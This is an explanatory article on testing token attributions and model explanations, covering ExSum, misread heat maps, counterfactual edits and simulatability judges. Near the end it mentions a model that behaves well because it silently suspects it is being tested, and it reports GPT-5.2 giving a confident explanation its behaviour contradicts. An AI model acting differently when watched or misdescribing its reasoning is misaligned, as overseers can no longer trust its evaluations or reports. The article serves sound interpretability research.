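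The impression about function words was also too simple. Only 64 percent of them scored between −0.05 and 0.05, and the researchers had to widen the range to between −0.07 and 0.12 on average to cover 90 percent. They attribute the tilt towards positive scores to SHAP's masking of words, which makes sentences ungrammatical, because the model rates ungrammatical sentences more negatively. A reader who saw "the" highlighted as positive might think the model associates the word with good films, when the score reflects the grammatical error created by masking it.

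Zhou and colleagues then simulated readers who generalise from 1, 10 or 30 explanations. The first reader started by assuming that more positive words have higher scores. The second took the middle 90 percent of the scores it had seen for a kind of word, and the third recorded a separate narrow range for each word. With ten explanations, the first two readers produced only one rule with a validity above 80 percent. This was the second reader's rule for function words, and it reached that level only when the examples were chosen at random. The first reader's rules did poorly in general. The third reader did best, but after 30 explanations it needed more than 500 ranges, still covered less than 60 percent of words, and often had very different ranges for similar words.

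With more data, the researchers wrote nine rules that together cover every word. They tuned the rules on 300 sentences to be about 90 percent valid and evaluated them on another 1,910. The table lists five of the rules and their metrics on the tuning sentences, as percentages.

| Kind of word | Range of scores | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative adjectives | −1 to −0.06 | 3.2 | 91.6 | 83.5 |
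| Strongly positive words | 0.01 to 1 | 5.1 | 91.9 | 40.0 |
| Weakly negative words | −1 to 0.05 | 5.7 | 91.7 | 31.4 |
| Function words | −0.07 to 0.12 (average) | 47.5 | 90.8 | 23.5 |
| Weakly positive words | −0.11 to 1 | 15.4 | 91.2 | 11.3 |

Negative adjectives are the only sentiment words in the table whose scores are both consistent and distinctive. The range for weakly positive words extends well below zero, so the model often seems to treat these words as evidence against a film. On the evaluation sentences, the nine rules together had a validity of 89.4 percent and a sharpness of 26.2 percent. This is a modest result for roughly three hours of work, since random scores would satisfy the rules about three quarters of the time.

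A rule can also depend on other words or on the model's answer. For a BERT model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing, the researchers expected a word that appears in both questions to have similar scores in each. About 90 percent of the time, the two scores were within 0.07 of each other when the model answered "no" and within 0.18 when it answered "yes".

All these rules predict attribution scores, not the model's outputs. A rule for the full stop at the end of a film review could help distinguish a shortcut from stored sentiment, because only a shortcut should push favourable reviews towards "negative". But a method that always credits the last token could also score the full stop in favour of "negative" in every review. The rule would then be valid and sharp even though the model did not use the full stop.

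### Reading the scores by eye

ExSum calculates its metrics from numerical attribution scores, but most people see those scores as coloured text. Schuff and colleagues collected 7,500 ratings of how important randomly coloured words seemed, and analysed them with a statistical model that allows for nonlinear relationships and for people who generally rate high or low.

Colour had by far the largest effect, so participants broadly followed the display. But their ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. Longer words have a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise. Ratings were higher in short sentences and for words with strong positive or negative sentiment. They also depended on how a word's colour ranked within its sentence, and they rose gradually during the experiment.

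The effect of sentiment suggests that people answered partly according to which words they would have used themselves. One participant saw the full stop in "Room was amazing." coloured red, could not see why it would matter, and gave it a 3 out of 7. Someone who reads highlights this way would underestimate the full stop's importance, both when a model uses it as a shortcut and when a model stores sentiment there.

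Two further studies tested whether the results generalised. In the first, 25 German speakers rated words in a fact-checking task, and capitalisation, position in the sentence and grammatical role also affected their ratings. In the second, 60 people rated English reviews with scores from integrated gradients instead of random ones. Only word length distorted ratings in all three studies. Showing the scores as bars above the words removed this effect, and adjusting the colours to correct for predicted misreadings removed the drift over time. Most other distortions remained under both displays.

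### Checking a suspicion on many examples

Highlights can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) studied how language models recall facts such as which river a bridge crosses. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to recognise the relation between two names just before the model produced the second one. They then divided the evidence for each probe decision among the prompt's tokens.

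In one correct example of the relation "crosses", the words "crosses" and "bridge" both had high scores. "Bridge" often appears in sentences about crossing rivers, but it doesn't state the relation. The probe was also more precise for relations whose examples used similar vocabulary. Both observations suggested that the probe might be relying on typical words instead of the relation itself.

Popovič and Färber checked this in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The probe chose among 16 relations after training on five examples of each. They used those examples to calculate how characteristic each word was of each relation, then compared these values with the attribution scores on new prompts. The average rank correlation was 0.095 to 0.115. They counted an attribution as strongly aligned with the vocabulary if the correlation was at least 0.30 and at least half of the positive credit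 fell on characteristic words. Only 5.3 to 7.7 percent of the probe's errors met that standard, and they conclude that typical words are not the main basis of its decisions.

This is much better evidence than one heat map, but it doesn't rule out the suspicion. Between 47.5 and 49.1 percent of the positive credit still fell on characteristic words, and it is hard to tell whether that is a lot without knowing how much would fall there by chance. Five examples per relation give only a rough list of typical words, which lowers the correlation. The correlation across all tokens could also be low if the probe relied on one or two words per prompt. However, credit on characteristic words does not prove a shortcut, because "crosses" is itself characteristic of its relation. The scores also explain the probe's decisions, not the language model's, so they can't show whether the model itself relies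 on "bridge".

### Patterns that hold in one dataset

A generalisation can hold throughout a large dataset and still fail elsewhere. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer and found a different pattern in each dataset. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described events, such as a battle or a football club's stadium plans. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

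Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the top sentences for one of 25 neurons or sentences drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the top-sentence sets and 14 percent of the random ones. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Both annotators also found patterns for 82 percent of the random directions tested in BERT's internal states, even though there is no particular reason to expect a random direction to represent a single concept. A consistent theme among top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents that theme.

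Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of BERT's internal space, and partly to the fact that similar sentences tend to lie close together there. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to share a topic. Annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns. The researchers did find directions with a more stable meaning. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed the word's frequency rising or falling steadily with the neuron's activity. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets.

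They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets, and the same advice applies to highlighted tokens. A rule for "drags" that is 90 percent valid on film reviews could fail on restaurant reviews, where the service drags, or on software instructions, where the user drags a file.

An explanation that closely matches a model's outputs on familiar inputs may not match them on unfamiliar ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets, then simplified the vectors that determine where the models attend. Simplified versions with only four dimensions left made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar bracket patterns, but often differed from them on new patterns, where the originals were still almost perfect. Another simplification, which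 put all the attention on a single position, did slightly better than the originals on brackets nested more deeply than in training. A simplified account can make a model look either less or more capable than it is, and checking the account only on familiar inputs would not reveal the error.

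## Testing the explanation on new inputs that contain the cue

In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) gave a language model short passages about two films and asked whether both were documentaries. Each passage called its film a documentary, and the model correctly answered "yes". The researchers explained this answer with integrated gradients and with DiffMask, which learns what tokens it can hide without changing the output much. Both methods gave high scores to the two occurrences of "documentary", so a reader would naturally conclude that the model had compared the two descriptions. The researchers then tested three altered versions, with "romance" replacing the first "documentary", the second, or both. The correct answer to all three was "no", but the model still answered "yes" each time.

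Three extra runs of the model refuted the reader's explanation, but they don't prove that the scores were wrong. Integrated gradients compares the real text with a baseline, typically a sequence of mask or padding tokens, while the reader had assumed a comparison between "documentary" and other genres. "Documentary" may have received its score because the model's output depended on having some description of each film, whatever the genre.

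### Predicting a change from the highlights

Ye and colleagues turned this check into a procedure for comparing attribution methods:

1. State a hypothesis about the model, such as that it compares the genres of the two films.
2. Write realistic counterfactual inputs, meaning changed versions that the model could plausibly meet in use. Run the model on them and record whether its answer changes.
3. Try to predict that result from the explanation of the original input alone.

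ExSum's rules predict attribution scores, whereas this procedure predicts the model's answers. The prediction depends on how much credit the replaced tokens received. Let *P* be the set of those tokens. For a method that scores single tokens, the total is

*f* = Σ *s*ᵢ, over the tokens *i* in *P*

Other methods score pairs of tokens, because answering a question means relating its words to words in a passage. Their total is

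*f* = Σ *s*ᵢⱼ, over the pairs in which *i* or *j* is in *P*

If *f* is above a threshold, the researchers predict that the answer will change.

The researchers insist on realistic inputs because deleting part of a question often leaves nonsense, and people have no firm expectations of how a model should answer nonsense. Realistic inputs are hard to write, and the researchers concede that one of their own, a romance film about smoking, is unlikely.

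The yes-or-no questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one passage. The researchers had four versions of each of 50 questions, including the original. The model, a version of RoBERTa, changed its answer for 52 percent of the questions.

Another 50 questions tested whether the model took the whole question into account. One asked how many people fit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a junior ice hockey team, played their home games. The researchers added a sentence giving the capacity of a different arena, the Tacoma Dome. This could mislead a model that just looks for a seating capacity. Here they based the prediction on how much of the question's credit fell on its main part rather than on the clause about the team. The added sentences changed 56 percent of the answers.

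In the table, accuracy is the percentage of questions for which a method correctly predicted whether the answer would change. AUC, the same measure as AUROC, is given as a percentage and shows how well the method ranked questions whose answers changed above the others.

| Method | Scores | Yes/no, accuracy | Yes/no, AUC | Two-part, accuracy | Two-part, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner result | None | 52 | – | 56 | – |
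| Model's confidence | None | 64 | 49.8 | 66 | 65.9 |
| LIME | Tokens | 72 | 73.6 | 74 | 71.4 |
| SHAP | Tokens | 72 | 70.5 | 76 | 75.0 |
| Integrated gradients | Tokens | 72 | 75.2 | 72 | 77.9 |
| DiffMask | Tokens | 66 | 60.2 | 68 | 62.3 |
| Archipelago | Pairs | 56 | 53.2 | 62 | 57.5 |
| Attention attribution | Pairs | 66 | 63.6 | 72 | 79.1 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | Pairs | 84 | 87.9 | 78 | 81.7 |

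Attention attribution applies integrated gradients to the attention weights instead of the embeddings. If *a*ᵢⱼ is the weight between two positions in one head, the score of that link is

*a*ᵢⱼ · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(α*A*)/∂*a*ᵢⱼ dα

where *f* is now the model's output and *A* stands for all the attention weights, which grow from zero to their real values together. Adding up the scores over heads and layers gives *s*ᵢⱼ. Ye and colleagues object that weights in later layers depend on those in earlier ones, so changing them all at once distorts the gradients. Their layer-wise version changes one layer at a time. In the documentary example, it gave little credit to pairs that contained "documentary". Its explanation looked less sensible than the others but agreed better with the model's behaviour.

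Ye and colleagues conclude that scoring pairs suits this kind of task better than scoring tokens. The table supports this only for the method they introduced in the same paper, since Archipelago also scores pairs and did worst of all the attribution methods. The new method's advantage is small on the two-part questions, where 78 percent against 76 means 39 correct predictions instead of 38. All the accuracies, but not the AUCs, are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each method's threshold to give its best result on these same questions.

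They repeated the test on 276 questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, using misleading sentences from earlier work. The two attention-based methods reached accuracies of 69 and 70 percent, LIME 68 percent and integrated gradients 62 percent, compared with 58 percent for the model's own confidence. So highlights help predict what a model will do on changed inputs, but someone who relies on token scores should expect to be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

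None of these methods can show the effect of some changes to the input, such as reordering the paragraphs, because they score words. When the researchers reordered the paragraphs, the answers often changed too, perhaps because the model had learned that the answer tends to be in the first paragraph.

### Inputs where the cue points to the wrong answer

Hand-written sets are small, but large datasets already contain many inputs that can test a suspected shortcut. *UNMASK* compares texts where the cue points to the wrong label with texts that lack the cue. For the film model, this would mean comparing favourable reviews that end with a full stop to favourable reviews that don't. If the model uses the full stop as evidence, it should label the first group "negative" more often.

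A two-proportion test shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of "negative" answers in the two groups, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of reviews, and *p* the share in both groups together, then

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √( *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) )

Suppose each group has 200 reviews, and the model answers "negative" for 60 percent of those with a full stop and 20 percent of those without. Then *p* is 0.4, the denominator is 0.049 and *z* is about 8.2. If the shares are 22 and 20 percent, *p* is 0.21, the denominator is 0.041 and *z* is about 0.5. *UNMASK* requires that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1 percent of the time, which corresponds to a *z* above 2.33. At this sample size, if the share without a full stop is 20 percent, the share with one must be slightly above 30 percent to meet that requirement.

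A small effect can produce a large *z* when the sample is large. With 20,000 reviews in each group, rates of 22 and 20 percent give a *z* of about 4.9, so the tester should also decide in advance how big a difference would matter.

Even a difference of 40 points may not come from the cue. People who end their reviews with full stops may also write longer reviews and praise films more mildly than people who use exclamation marks. If the model misclassifies mild praise, it will make more errors on the reviews with full stops even if it doesn't use the punctuation. To rule this out, the tester needs pairs of texts that differ only in the cue.

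### Edited pairs

*UNMASK* uses one language model, GPT-4o, to rewrite each text so that the cue disappears and the correct label stays the same. A program confirms that the cue is gone, and a different language model checks the label. For each pair, the researchers then calculate

Δ*p* = *p*(suspected label, edited text) − *p*(suspected label, original text)

They count a cue as used if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is significant in a paired test.

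They tested ten cues on BERT and RoBERTa. The task was to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. One cue was negation words in the second sentence, which are associated with contradiction in the training data. All ten cues passed the comparison of groups for both models, but only nine remained for BERT and six for RoBERTa after the edits. Comparing the groups alone would have attributed four shortcuts to RoBERTa that the edits did not confirm.

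The only cue that failed the test for both models was a word like "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. This cue had the strongest association with its label in the training data. The researchers conclude that neither model uses it, but they had only 27 pairs. The average fall was 7.4 points, almost the same as the 7.9 points for negation words, which passed with 421 pairs. The researchers estimate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed in BERT, so it is safer to treat the models' use of this cue as undecided.

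The researchers also used the edits to test lists of sentiment words, such as "terrible" and "superb", on BERT models trained on two sets of film reviews. Surprisingly, none of the 13 lists they could test passed, and the average change in probability was below 1 point. Each edit had to preserve the review's sentiment, so "terrible" would typically be replaced with another way of expressing the same complaint. The researchers say that the models have learned to ignore these words, but the result shows only that the models don't depend on those particular words. Similarly, replacing "drags" with "crawls" wouldn't show that the film model ignores "drags".

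A program can replace a full stop with another mark with little risk of error, but editing words is harder. A reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 6 had changed the correct label, for example by softening "never" to "rarely". *UNMASK* also usually removes several cues at once if they occur in the same text, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each cue.

Comparing groups before making any edits saves work, but it can miss tokens that the model uses to cancel noise. In the earlier suppressor example, the magazine's name never leads the model to a wrong rating, so both magazines would have the same share of unfavourable ratings. For such a token, the tester should skip the group comparison and start with the edited pairs.

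### What each reading predicts

The table lists what should happen to the film model's answer if the full stop is a shortcut, a place where the model stores its verdict, or an artifact of the attribution method. "Removing" the full stop means replacing it with another mark, such as a semicolon, so the sentence still has an ending.

| Reading | Add the full stop to a favourable review | Remove it from an unfavourable review | Keep it and turn the complaints into praise |
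|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Answer moves towards "negative" | Answer moves towards "positive" | Answer moves towards "positive", but less far than without the full stop |
| Stored verdict | Little change | Little change if another position can store the verdict | Answer follows the praise |
| Method artifact | Little change | Little change | Answer follows the praise |

Adding a full stop to a favourable review would reveal a real shortcut, because the review contains no complaint that could produce a "negative" answer by itself. Removing the full stop, the most obvious test, will miss the shortcut if "drags" alone is enough for that answer.

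The rows for a stored verdict and an artifact are nearly identical because in both cases the model doesn't treat the full stop itself as evidence. Changing the wording won't reliably distinguish them, so the tester has to patch the model's state at the full stop. Many purposes don't require this distinction. For example, someone who only wants to know whether the model penalises full stops can end the test once the shortcut's predictions have failed.

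The cue is best tested on favourable and unfavourable reviews separately. Take the logit of "negative" minus the logit of "positive", and suppose that replacing a semicolon with a full stop raises this difference from 2.7 to 3.5 in an unfavourable review and from −3.2 to −2.4 in a favourable one. The full stop adds 0.8 both times, as a shortcut to "negative" would. Now suppose that the difference rises from 2.9 to 3.5 in the unfavourable review but falls from −3.2 to −3.8 in the favourable one. The full stop then strengthens whichever verdict the words support, perhaps because the model stores a verdict more reliably there than at a semicolon. The average change across both kinds of review would be zero, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the full stop has no effect.

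The "documentary" example partly fits the bottom row, because removing the highlighted word didn't change the answer. But the edit also changed the genre, which was the relevant content, and the answer didn't follow that change either. The edits therefore rule out one explanation but don't identify another. The model may answer "yes" to most questions of this form, or it may respond to something else in the two passages.

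### Asking a judge to predict the answers

The tests so far check one explanation of one model, whereas simulatability experiments measure whether a kind of explanation generally helps an observer predict a model's answers. The observer predicts answers to new inputs with and without the explanation, and the score is the gain in accuracy. Human observers are expensive, so recent studies use a language model instead.

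Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* with 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD. Three small models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) answered both questions in each pair. The judge, GPT-5-mini, received the passage, the original question, the model's answer to it and the new question, and had to predict the model's answer to the new question word for word. A version of SHAP for generated text produced the attributions, and a fixed template turned the highest-scoring piece of text into a statement that the model had mainly relied on it. The table gives the lowest and highest gains for the three models.

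| Explanation shown to the judge | Gain in exact matches (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring token | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| That sentence and its top token | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Model's own explanation, written after its answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning, written before its answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |

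Showing the judge the three highest-scoring tokens instead of one hardly helped, and showing the top token with the top sentence gave smaller gains than showing the sentence alone. On these figures, highlighted tokens are nearly useless to the judge.

The new inputs limit what we can conclude from this, because each one asks another question about the same passage as the original. Suppose a passage describes a bridge, the original question asks when it opened, and the attribution correctly highlights "1937". If the new question asks who designed the bridge, "1937" is still in the passage but is irrelevant to the answer, so an accurate token attribution would score close to zero. The experiment never changes the highlighted token, so it doesn't test what a reader would expect to happen if that token were different.

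The gain from highlighted sentences is also hard to interpret. Hong and Roth suggest that a sentence gives the judge context that a single word lacks, but the judge could already read the whole passage. They also trained small models to imitate the three models' answers, with and without explanations. For the attributions, the gains from this training correlated weakly or negatively with the judge's gains. The sentences may have helped the judge for reasons largely unrelated to how the models worked.

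### When the judge doesn't need the explanation

A judge can predict many of a model's answers just by doing the same task. If the film model classifies 95 percent of reviews correctly, a judge who classifies them all correctly will predict 95 percent of the model's answers without knowing anything about the model. An explanation could then improve the judge's predictions by at most 5 percentage points.

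In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found signs that language models behave this way as judges. The judges saw some texts with the studied model's answers and, in one version of the experiment, each word's LIME score. They then predicted the model's answers to new texts, for which they got no explanations. To make the task harder, the researchers chose the new texts so that the model had answered half of them wrongly.

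On film reviews from IMDB, the judges' predictions matched the correct sentiment almost every time, whether or not they had seen an explanation, so they were evidently classifying the reviews themselves. That strategy could predict only about half of the model's answers, because the model was wrong on the other half. On several other datasets, a judge with no information about the model, only the task and the class names, still scored above 70 percent, so it must have shared at least 40 percent of the model's errors.

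Attributions slightly improved the predictions of three of the four judges, the exception being Llama-3.1-8B. Explicitly telling the judge to imitate the other model generally made its predictions worse. Explanations helped most clearly on difficult tasks, such as telling annoyance from anger. Poché and colleagues don't claim that the judges ignored the explanations. Their judges had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Larger judges might make better use of highlights, but they would also be better at the task itself.

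If the class names are hidden to remedy this, so that the judge has to learn what "Class_0" means from the examples, an explanation can score well just by revealing the name. When the researchers supplied explanations that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon", they scored higher than every real concept-based method. Highlights on "superb" and "dreadful" would probably reveal hidden sentiment labels in the same way, even if the model under study also relied on punctuation.

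For a suspected shortcut, it is better to keep the names and choose inputs where the shortcut and the task lead to different answers. A judge who only recognises that a review is favourable will mispredict the output of a model that gives it a lower rating because of its full stop. The favourable reviews with full stops that *UNMASK* would select are therefore also good for testing a judge.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, account for the judge's own ability by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

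normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises a judge's accuracy from 95 to 97 percent, the normalised gain is 0.02/0.05, or 40 percent. Judges often can't reach the maximum of 100 percent, because many language models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For one of the models in the study, Qwen3-32B, even a judge who always knew the most likely answer would have had a normalised gain of only 78 percent.

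Mayne and colleagues studied written explanations that 18 models gave for their own answers, but their controls would also suit attributions. The new inputs came from real data and differed from the originals in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. The explanations gave normalised gains of 11 to 37 percent. The researchers then replaced each explanation with one that a different model had written for the same answer, and 88 to 95 percent of the normalised gain remained in each family of models. So most of the benefit came from having a plausible reason for the answer, and only a small part from information about the particular model. A study of attributions could give the judge another model's highlights for the same answer, and count only the additional gain from the model's own highlights.

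Mayne and colleagues also argue that changing one feature at a time is too simple, because it doesn't show how features combine. Editing a full stop is that kind of change, but it is still the right way to test whether the mark affects the answer. Finding out how far the effect extends then requires a wider range of real reviews. If the new inputs differ too much from the original, however, the judge has to guess what the model knows about the world as well as how it reasons.

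### Confident explanations that mislead

Explanations can improve predictions on average even when some of them mislead. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, about 5 to 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five judges to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. The explanation was clear and general, and anyone who believed it would have predicted that the model would let the car continue in both cases.

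Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, trained models to explain their own behaviour, using explanations from thousands of experiments with edited prompts. The trained models' explanations helped weak judges predict the effects of new edits but misled strong judges, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Trusting such a claim probably hurts a strong judge's predictions more, since its own reading of the conversation is already fairly good.

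Karvonen and colleagues also gave judges three tools that describe a model's internal states, but none improved the predictions. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and Gemma-3-27B as the model under study, the AUROC was 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. The tools' descriptions often covered both the edited feature and the behaviour but hardly ever included a causal link between them, so the judge had to infer the connection, much as a reader does with a highlighted token.

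One of these inferences was wrong because the judge relied on what a token seemed to mean. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", a famous streamer's channel. For the token "xqc", a tool that describes Gemma's state in words produced text about famous streamers, and the judge concluded that Gemma had chosen the channel for its fame. But "xqc" was also in the prompt, as the default setting of an unrelated function. When the researchers changed that default to an invented channel name, Gemma stopped choosing "xqc". Gemma had copied the default, and the judge's explanation was closer to the truth before it saw the tool's description.

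In another of their cases, the wording did matter. Gemma had to explain a program containing a function "randomNum(max, min)", which adds *min* to a random whole number below *max*. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", without changing the program's behaviour, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts. Someone who saw "max" and "min" highlighted in a heat map and concluded that the names had misled the model would have been right, but those tokens would look just as convincing there as "xqc".

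Running the edited prompt many times settled both cases. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each version. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it changed the rate by 15 or less, and they excluded everything in between. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 edits, cost one or two dollars. At that price, anyone with access to the model has little reason to rely on a judge or their own reading of a highlight instead of testing the explanation with a simple edit.

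Not every explanation can be tested with such an edit. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that behaves well because it suspects, without mentioning it, that it is being tested. That suspicion may not come from any single token in the prompt, and a tester who rewrites the prompt to remove it will change many other things.
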